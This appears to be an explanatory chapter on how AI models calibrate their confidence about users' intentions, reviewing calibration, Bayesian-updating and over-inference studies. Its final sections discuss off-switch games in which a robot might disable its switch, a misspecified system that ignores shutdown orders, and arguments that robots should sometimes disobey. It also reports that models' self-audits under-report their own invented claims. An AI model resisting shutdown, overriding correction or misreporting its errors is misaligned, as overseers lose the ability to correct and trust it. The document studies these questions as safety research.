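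Suppose the evaluator has reliable marks for 50 independent claims made with 90% confidence. A calibrated assistant will get 45 right on average, and the standard error of the share it gets right is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}}\approx0.042$$

For a calibrated assistant that makes 50 claims about intentions at 90% confidence, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points. If the evaluator calls an assistant overconfident when it gets 40 or fewer right, a calibrated assistant will fail about 2.5% of the time. But an assistant that is right only 80% of the time will pass 44% of the time, so this test can miss 10 points of overconfidence. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 claims.

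The uncertainty is larger if the claims concern only a few people, because an assistant that misunderstands someone is likely to be wrong about her repeatedly. Suppose the assistant makes ten claims about each of five users, and the results for the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The 50 claims then provide about as much information as 13.5 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 8 points.

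A clustered bootstrap can account for this. It repeatedly draws users at random, with replacement, keeping each user's data together, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a version of this method because each of the 53 people who ran the experiments contributed many related results. With only five users, even this method gives a rough answer.

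Testing more claims about an intention won't correct errors in the substitute used to check them, such as a judge's verdicts. If a judge marks 10% of claims wrongly at random, an assistant that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 82% of the time.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The evaluator also has to decide which kind of confidence to test. A language model can provide at least four, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that good calibration in one doesn't guarantee good calibration in another.

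Token probabilities are the probabilities a model gives to the words or word fragments of its answer, and they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only this text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The AUROC of the token scores rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases. Whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better could therefore depend on which text came before the answer when the researchers measured the token probabilities.

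Rescaled probabilities are token probabilities adjusted to match past accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options by a number T. If T is 16.5, odds of 10,000 to 1 become about 1.7 to 1. The evaluator needs marked examples to choose T, so for intentions this method depends on one of the four substitutes.

Stated confidence is what a model reports when asked how sure it is. It can be collected even when the developer doesn't publish token probabilities, but it may contain little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

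The last kind is agreement between samples, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. In Ding's experiments, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. If a model has learned a stereotype about accountants, it may repeat it in all 50 samples. Different models can share errors too, so a panel of models doesn't solve the problem.

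Ding also compared agreement with two other measures, stated confidence and the probability a smaller model gave to its own answer being true. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, but with only 50 questions the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.57, so the test was too small to rank the three measures. These studies also used questions with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence on beliefs about people.

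### Which piece did she mean?

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared several kinds of confidence on a simple question about intention, which was which puzzle piece a person meant. The person and an AI system solved a puzzle together. The person could see a target pattern of four blocks, and the system had 24 pieces, many of them similar. She described a piece, such as "the pink piece", and the system had to identify it and place it. The researchers marked the intended piece by hand for each turn so they could score the system against it.

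The main comparison used 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53.4% were correct. The researchers measured the model's confidence in each placement in three ways. The raw signal was the token probability of the piece number in the model's reply. The rescaled signal was that probability after temperature scaling with T = 16.5. For the stated belief, they separately asked the model to give a probability for each of the 24 pieces.

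| Signal | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Rescaled probability | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Stated belief | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

The raw signal was overconfident by about 44 points on average. Rescaling removed nearly all of this overconfidence, but the rescaled signal had almost the same values for right and wrong placements, and its AUROC was the lowest of the three. Although much better calibrated, it was therefore no more useful than the raw signal for deciding when to ask "Which pink piece?"

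Temperature scaling uses a single temperature, T, for all turns, so it mainly corrects the overall level of confidence and adds no information about which turns are difficult. In the experiment, it still reversed the order of roughly a quarter of all pairs of turns, because the researchers could see only the 20 most likely tokens and had to give the missing ones a fixed low score. The differences in AUROC between the three signals were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that rescaling made the signal worse.

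None of the three signals was very good. A system that always stated its average accuracy, 53.4%, would have a Brier score of 0.249, about the same as the best signal. Poelitz and colleagues preferred the stated belief because it combined fairly good calibration with some ability to detect errors. It was also available for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which didn't provide token probabilities in their setup.

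### When the average looks right

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence about a group, as in the earlier example of people writing in a second language. This is harder to detect when the group is small. Suppose an assistant always states 90% confidence and is right about 92% of day workers and 72% of night workers, who are a tenth of all users. It is right 90% of the time overall, but a random sample of 50 claims would include only about five for night workers, too few to reveal the overconfidence.

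The evaluator therefore needs enough marked claims for each group that matters, and should choose the groups in advance. If a calibrated assistant took the 50-claim test separately for 20 groups, it would have a 39% chance of getting 40 or fewer claims right in at least one group by luck.

Calibration can vary by subject as well as by person. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) found in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that token-based uncertainty predicted errors much better in some exam subjects than in others, even within a single small model.

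The puzzle study had a similar problem. On average, the stated belief was only about 1 point too confident. But 228 of the 554 placements came from the first two puzzles in sessions where the person couldn't see the AI system's board, and only 36.4% of these were correct, compared with about 65% of the rest. For those 228 placements, the stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones.

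The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with altered instructions and boards. When the instructions were vaguer, the models made more errors and spread their stated beliefs over more pieces, as they should. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the beliefs hardly spread. Instead, the models often rated a look-alike most probable and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right piece. Averaging results over all boards could hide this overconfidence.

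### Does a warning help the other person?

Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether people could use the system's uncertainty. They showed 210 participants recordings of the early puzzles and asked whether they would accept each placement. Different groups saw different information:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
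| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with warnings on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same description, with warnings based on the model's stated belief | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped, because they could compare it with what the person had asked for. Adding warnings, such as a statement that the system was unsure, helped further when the researchers used the right answers to decide where the warnings should go, which a real system couldn't do.

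The more realistic version added a warning whenever the model's stated belief was spread widely enough. It put 29 warnings on wrong placements and 13 on correct ones, so about 69% were justified. But roughly 64% of all placements in these puzzles were wrong, so random warnings would have been right almost as often. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 87% to 49% when a warning appeared. Participants who saw these warnings were no better at telling right from wrong than those who saw only the description, and may have been worse.

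The participants judged recordings, so they couldn't ask the system questions. The models seldom asked for clarification. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Only GPT-5 asked significantly more often on turns where the original system had chosen the wrong piece.

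## How well do language models set their confidence about other agents?

In the puzzle study, a model interpreted one request at a time. An assistant that keeps working with the same person also has to revise its beliefs as she makes more choices, and it makes claims about her in what it writes. Language models have done poorly at both, although recent results suggest that some of these problems can be fixed.

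### Learning a stranger's taste in flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then says which she prefers. For each feature, she has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, and the model has to infer this from her choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights.

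The models were compared with a program that starts by giving equal probability to all 624 possible users and then applies Bayes' rule exactly. Even this program can't be right every time, because five choices among three flights can produce at most 3⁵, or 243, different records, too few to tell 624 users apart.

| Who recommends | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
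| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so Gemma learned almost nothing. Llama 3 70B learned the most, but after five rounds it was only as accurate as the Bayesian program was after one. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds.

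Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose, and another learned from the Bayesian program, whose recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds, Gemma was right 61% of the time when trained on the correct answers and 76% when trained on the program's guesses. The other two models showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that the program's guesses depend only on what the user has shown so far, while the correct answer also depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer.

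The skill carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% to 66%, even though it had not been trained on hotels. Its accuracy on a shopping task with real products rose from 54% to 73%.

The results were different with 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues think this is because people have predictable tastes, such as preferring cheap flights. These models had a good prior and made little use of what each person chose. The models trained on the program's guesses did improve, and they beat the program. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and the program doesn't allow for this. It treats each set of preferences as either compatible or incompatible with a choice, which amounts to assuming an infinite β.

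### The right flight with the wrong probability

These scores count correct recommendations, so they don't measure how sure a model was. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the trained models, mainly Gemma. They separately examined the flight a model recommends (its best action), the probabilities it gives to all three flights (its choice policy), and its belief about what the user prefers. They estimated the belief with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity.

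The Gemma trained on the program's guesses recommended the same flight as the program in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. It was also better at being uncertain when the program was.

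Its recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. The researchers checked this by feeding the beliefs they had read from the network into an explicit calculation of which flight was best. The same calculation showed that the version trained on correct answers had information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. Copying beliefs into it from the other version improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the other version's.

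Both versions were more decisive than the Bayesian program, putting more probability on the flight they chose. For a closer comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues set the program's β to 4. If one of two flights has an expected utility 0.5 higher, the program gives that flight a probability of 62% with a β of 1 and 88% with a β of 4.

This may be because training rewarded the model for naming the program's top choice, whether that flight had a 40% or a 95% chance of being the one the user wanted. A model that learns to do this perfectly will give the top choice a probability near 100% in both cases. A company that read this probability as confidence about what the user wanted would overestimate how well its assistant could predict her preferences.

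### Coins, films and symptoms

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measured how models' probabilities change as evidence arrives. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model was given 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and repeatedly predicted the next flip. The correct probability comes from the flat-prior formula used earlier for curt messages. After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, the probability of another head is 16/22, or 73%.

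The small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models were better at telling the coins apart, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

In a second test, a model saw one user's ratings of 50 films. It had to say which of four types of user she was and predict how she would rate another film. The researchers hid the titles and genres, so it had to rely on the pattern of ratings. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian answer on average, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap:

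| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for her next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The three largest models were best at inferring the type of user, but their probabilities for the user's next rating were further from the Bayesian answer than the smaller models' were. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can learn something about a user without reliably using it in their predictions. Adding the inferred type to the prompt helped some models, but the gains were modest and uneven. Some of the distance from the Bayesian answer was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average ratings while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

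Another part of the gap may come from the researchers' method, which took probabilities from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the most likely option, it will look well calibrated about the user's type, which should be almost certain after 50 ratings, but overconfident about a single rating, which stays uncertain. Suppose the right forecast is 30% for three stars, 40% for four and 30% for five. A model that puts everything on four stars gets the average rating exactly right but has a distance of 60. The same tendency would push its coin predictions towards 0% or 100%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that such questions don't directly measure a model's belief.

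Their medical test is harder to explain in this way. Each simulated patient described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true style. But the models' errors in judging urgency stayed roughly constant throughout the conversation. Several models made smaller errors when the prompt stated the style they had inferred, so they had the information but hadn't fully used it. Even with accurate patients, the models misjudged 54% to 95% of urgent cases, often by calling them emergencies.

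In another test, models judged whether a Reddit poster was to blame for a conflict. They gave a lower probability of blame when they talked with a simulated poster than when they read the same facts. This bias shrank in the larger models as more facts came out, but it didn't disappear. An assistant that hears only one person's side of an office dispute could be biased in the same way.

### When the interaction goes on for longer

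*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that language models got worse at updating their beliefs over long interactions. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games where a player has to infer something hidden, such as another player's cards. In one game, the opponent picks between two actions in every round with fixed probabilities.

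The opponent's strategy stayed the same, so the order of past rounds shouldn't have mattered, and each new round should usually have changed the estimate less than the one before. But the models' internal estimates gave extra weight to the first and most recent rounds, and their updates moved further from Bayes' rule as the interaction continued. Extra weight on recent rounds would be sensible if the opponent were a person who might change.

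The researchers also compared each model's answers about the hidden facts with a linear probe's predictions from the model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate in four of five tests. Because the researchers had trained the probes on the true answers, a probe might have done some of the inference itself. To check this, they trained a linear model on the raw information in the prompt. It nearly matched the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, but stayed near chance on two harder targets. The language models therefore seem to have inferred more than they reported.

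The models didn't make good use of the beliefs the probes found, though. Acting optimally on them would have improved the result in about 95% of games. Writing those beliefs into the prompt made the models' actions follow them more closely, but didn't consistently improve their results. An assistant that negotiates for a user could therefore have fairly accurate beliefs about the other side, but report less accurate ones when asked and make a poor offer.

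### What reasoning changes

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what changes when a model can reason at length before answering or run code. Their models guessed an animal from answers to yes-or-no questions and identified invented proteins from the results of experiments. In the protein task, the environment fixed the prior and the probability of each result, so the researchers could compare the model's stated probabilities with a Bayesian calculation.

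They also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. A model that gives 60% to one of two possible outcomes and 50% to the other is inconsistent, because betting at those probabilities would mean paying 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1, and losing 0.10 whatever happened.

Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler protein tasks and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

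This suggests that a current model with the right tools can also handle the arithmetic in the flight task, for example by writing a program that lists all 624 users. Qiu and colleagues found little benefit from step-by-step prompts, but they used older models without specific training in reasoning.

Setting confidence about real people takes more than arithmetic. The protein task supplied the possible answers and the probability of each result, but no one can supply these for the reasons behind a curt message.

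### Three facts and a flat full of furniture

An assistant also expresses confidence through what it asserts. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference, which is asserting something about a user that the evidence doesn't support. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three facts about a user, for example that he is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. It then does six tasks, such as writing him a dating profile or describing what his home might look like.

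Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge. It listed every claim about the user in each answer and gave it one of four labels:

- **Grounded:** the claim restates one of the facts.
- **Reasonable:** it goes one common-sense step beyond them.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on what people of that occupation or group are supposedly like.
- **Fabricated:** nothing in the facts supports it.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims with either of the last two labels. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-4o mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3-8B, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. Across 143,616 claims, the rates ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Newer models may have different rates.

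The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 9% | 18% | 27% |

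The fact that a man climbs can suggest a gift for him, but none of the three facts describes his furniture. A recommendation letter has to mention achievements, so the models made some up.

Stereotypes accounted for only about a quarter of the unsupported claims. All 12 models still over-inferred more about users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who does yoga, than about users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The average rates were 45% and 37%. The models may have relied less on stereotypes when the facts clashed with them.

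The overall rates are high partly because of what the researchers asked for. The instructions told the models to be "specific and personalized", and the home task asked what they thought the user's home looked like, which invites a guess. The judge was also strict about claims that the request itself implied. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the judge counted the claim that he was planning a weekend trip as fabricated. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are an upper bound.

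All the rates also depend on a single judge model. One person labeled 400 of the same claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on whether a claim was supported in 95% of cases. The person found 208 unsupported claims and the judge found 200, so the judge doesn't seem to have been too harsh. But the two could share the same idea of what counts as a reasonable inference. Claude Opus 4.6 also comes from the same developer as the judge, and no second judge model checked whether that affected Opus's score.

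### Can a model catch its own inventions?

Each model also audited its own answers using the same four labels. The audits were a poor guide to which model invented the least:

| Model | Unsupported claims by its own count | Unsupported claims by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

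Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60, so the models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true correlation could be close to zero. Either way, reporting the least over-inference isn't a good reason for a company to choose a model. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more strictly than others.

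The audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For each model, the researchers tested how well its audit identified the answers in which the judge found an above-average share of unsupported claims. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-Plus, where 0.5 is chance. This test ranked whole answers rather than single claims, and some of the success may have come from differences between tasks. A model would score above 0.5 if it only rated descriptions of homes as containing more invention than gift ideas.

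The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly what they could reasonably infer from the three facts. The models had to mark each item as stated or inferred and explain their reasoning. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect.

Sun and colleagues take this to mean that models can recognise which inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway when personalising an answer. Similarly, when a memory was outdated, models could often report that the fact had changed and still act on the old one. But the two MirageBench figures aren't fully comparable, because in the direct question, models were asked only for reasonable inferences, and a claim can lack support without being incorrect. A company could still probably reduce over-inference by having the model list what the facts support before it answers, though MirageBench didn't test this or any other remedy.

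### Is an unsupported claim an overconfident belief?

Asserting something without evidence is a different fault from having a miscalibrated belief. Calibration compares confidence with truth, and MirageBench's four labels don't depend on either, so a guess about the user's home counts as fabricated even if it is correct.

Suppose an assistant gives a 30% probability that the climber lives in a minimalist flat, and 30% of such guesses are right. Its belief is perfectly calibrated, but if it then writes "your minimalist flat", it asserts something it estimates is probably false. Better probabilities wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in what the assistant chose to say. Conversely, an assistant that is 90% sure a user is hostile after three curt messages is badly overconfident, even if it never says so.

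The low error rate on the direct question suggests that many of the unsupported claims were careless assertions rather than firm beliefs. MirageBench can't confirm this because the researchers didn't ask the models how likely each claim was to be true. They could ask this and compare the answers with the users' full profiles. Part of the data already exists, since the judge marked whether claims agree with the profiles. But each profile has only 15 attributes, which is too little information to check most claims about a user's furniture.

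The two faults become linked when an assistant stores what it has asserted, because an unsupported assertion can then become an overconfident belief. Suppose the assistant is 30% confident that a user lives in a minimalist flat, saves the claim without that figure, and treats it as 95% certain in a later conversation. The odds it assigns to the claim have risen by a factor of 44, although the user has revealed nothing new.

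In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues studied how such entries build up by having models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation with each of two invented users. GPT-5.5's average number of inferred attributes rose from 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and it removed only 0.4% of its entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, replaced most of its entries each round and ended with about as many as it started with.

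Two users are far too few to estimate how fast real profiles would grow. The instructions also required the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. Still, it is worrying that GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time.

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. The labels would help the model recognize guesses in later conversations. Each inferred entry should probably also keep its probability, since some inferences are much more likely to be true than others.

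### Preferences that don't apply today

An assistant can also misapply a preference that the user really has. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. An assistant that finds the stored preference may recommend fast tracks. It is right about her general taste but too confident that the taste applies to this request.

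In the RPEval benchmark, people and models decide whether a stored preference should be ignored, play a supporting part or determine the answer. When the right decision was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt included a reminder to consider whether each preference applied. When the memory held three to eight irrelevant preferences, people correctly ignored all of them in 75% of cases, and no model did so in more than 12%.

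Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, though the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all when there was only one preference to ignore. The four models tested are no longer the newest, so the trend needs testing on current ones.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, applies inverse planning to the wording of the request. It considers how a user with these preferences would have phrased the request if she had wanted one thing or another. If i is the intention, q the request and m the stored preferences, then:

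$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user wants a strong rhythm 60% of the time when she asks for music. She asks for something to help her sleep 1% of the time when she wants a strong rhythm, and 20% of the time when she wants something calm. If she asks for something to help her sleep, the odds that she wants a strong rhythm are 60/40 × 1/20, or 0.075, a probability of about 7%. An assistant that used only her stored taste would still estimate 60%.

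RP-Reasoner improved the models' accuracy at identifying intentions by about 35%. It also fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. This result doesn't show how often the method would spoil a good answer, because the set contained only bad ones.

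## What should a machine do while it is unsure?

An assistant that is 60% sure what a user wants can act on its best guess, ask her first, or choose an option that does little harm if the guess is wrong. The best choice depends on how unsure the assistant is, how bad a mistake would be, and how reliable her answer would be.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple version of this choice. A robot wants to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure how much a planned action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

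Let U be the worth of the action to her, and let switching off be worth 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gain over the best the robot could do without her is:

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, because at worst she makes the choice the robot would have made anyway. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the gain is:

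$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of a point.

Suppose the office assistant is about to send a report to a client on a user's behalf. Its best guess is that sending the report is worth 1 to her. The value of checking with her first depends on the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Chance that sending it would harm her | Gain from a veto |
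|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 |

Suppose also that interrupting her makes her worse off by 0.1. If the assistant correctly believes that the standard deviation is 2, it asks, and she is better off by 0.30 on average, even after the interruption. If it wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 0.5, it expects her to gain only 0.004 from the question, which is less than 0.1, so it sends the report without asking. It would ask only if it believed the standard deviation was above about 1.07. Its best guess is the same in both cases, so overconfidence can make a system skip a useful question even when its best guess is right.

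Too little confidence is also a problem. If the standard deviation is 0.5 but the assistant believes it is 2, it will keep giving up 0.1 for answers worth 0.004. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies would therefore make it easier to correct but less useful.

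The robot also has to treat her decision as evidence about U. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching itself off. The game has only one step, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

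### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes veto good actions and approve bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a less extreme case with the same noisy-choice rule that observers use to interpret behaviour. In terms of the rationality coefficient β, the person lets the action go ahead with probability:

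$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta U)}$$

With this rule and a normal belief, letting her decide is worthwhile, before counting the cost of asking, exactly when:

$$\beta > \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The robot's belief makes a value u exp(2μu/σ²) times as probable as its opposite, −u. The person is exp(βu) times as likely to judge the sign correctly as wrongly. Deferring helps when the second factor is larger, which means that her judgement is more reliable than the robot's best guess.

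Suppose an assistant's estimate of an action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Letting a person veto the action is then worthwhile if β, which measures how reliably she chooses the better option, is above 0.5. If β is 1, she wrongly vetoes an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but letting her decide still gains 0.21 on average compared with acting without her. An assistant that believes the standard deviation is 0.5 would require a β above 8, and would expect to lose 0.23 by letting the same person decide. An overconfident assistant can therefore dismiss a useful correction as a human error.

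*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns about a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes disobey. They prove that a robot that uses a correct model to infer a person's preferences from her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her preferences. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a child who accidentally turns on manual driving.

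The proof holds only if the robot's model of the person is correct. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant concerns obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The paper therefore recommends including too many possible concerns rather than too few.

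They also designed a check for missing concerns. The robot obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and works out what it would have done based on that estimate. If its model is adequate, their estimation method should almost always lead it to choose what she ordered. If it would often have chosen something else, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it was complete.

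### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system's uncertainty doesn't protect a person from every mistake in the system's model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a system tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The system knows only that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the system believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. It would then prefer the risky action whatever θ is, so no order from the person could change its choice.

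The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The other cases can gain at most 1.45 on average. An off switch doesn't help if the faulty system can ignore it, because the system is sure that going ahead is better. It is uncertain about θ but not about the formula, which contains the error.

Carey then considers a system that always shuts down when told to. The person can order the safe action and press the off switch if the system does something else. This gives an average of 0.9 unless the faulty system can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, in which case it will, and the loss returns.

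The check by Milli and colleagues can also miss an error. Suppose the system's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The system will record the person choosing that action every time, predict her perfectly, pass the check and then carry out the bad version. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, not on all the system's beliefs being correct.

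These invented games show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The failures are consistent with misspecification, under which an observer can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis. For the office assistant, a sensible precaution is to have ordinary code block it from sending files outside the company without approval, however confident it is. The assistant can use its own estimate of uncertainty for smaller decisions, such as how long a reply should be.

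### What people want an assistant to do

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Dey, Das and colleagues at Meta and the University of Southern California studied what an assistant should do with a preference it remembers. They classify a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it.

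For example, a user tells an assistant that she likes savoury food. Some weeks afterwards she talks about trying the bakeries near her home, and in the end she remarks that she now likes sweet things too. An assistant could use the remembered preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or say that it has updated its view. The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages, with three people judging each one, and asked which kind of reply they preferred:

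| Reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the remembered preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check the preference | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Announce an update | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted to be asked about something they had already settled. When the evidence was uncertain, they split almost equally among an open question, a check and a choice of options. The study treated all three as acceptable in that case. When a preference had been revised, it accepted any response except using the old preference.

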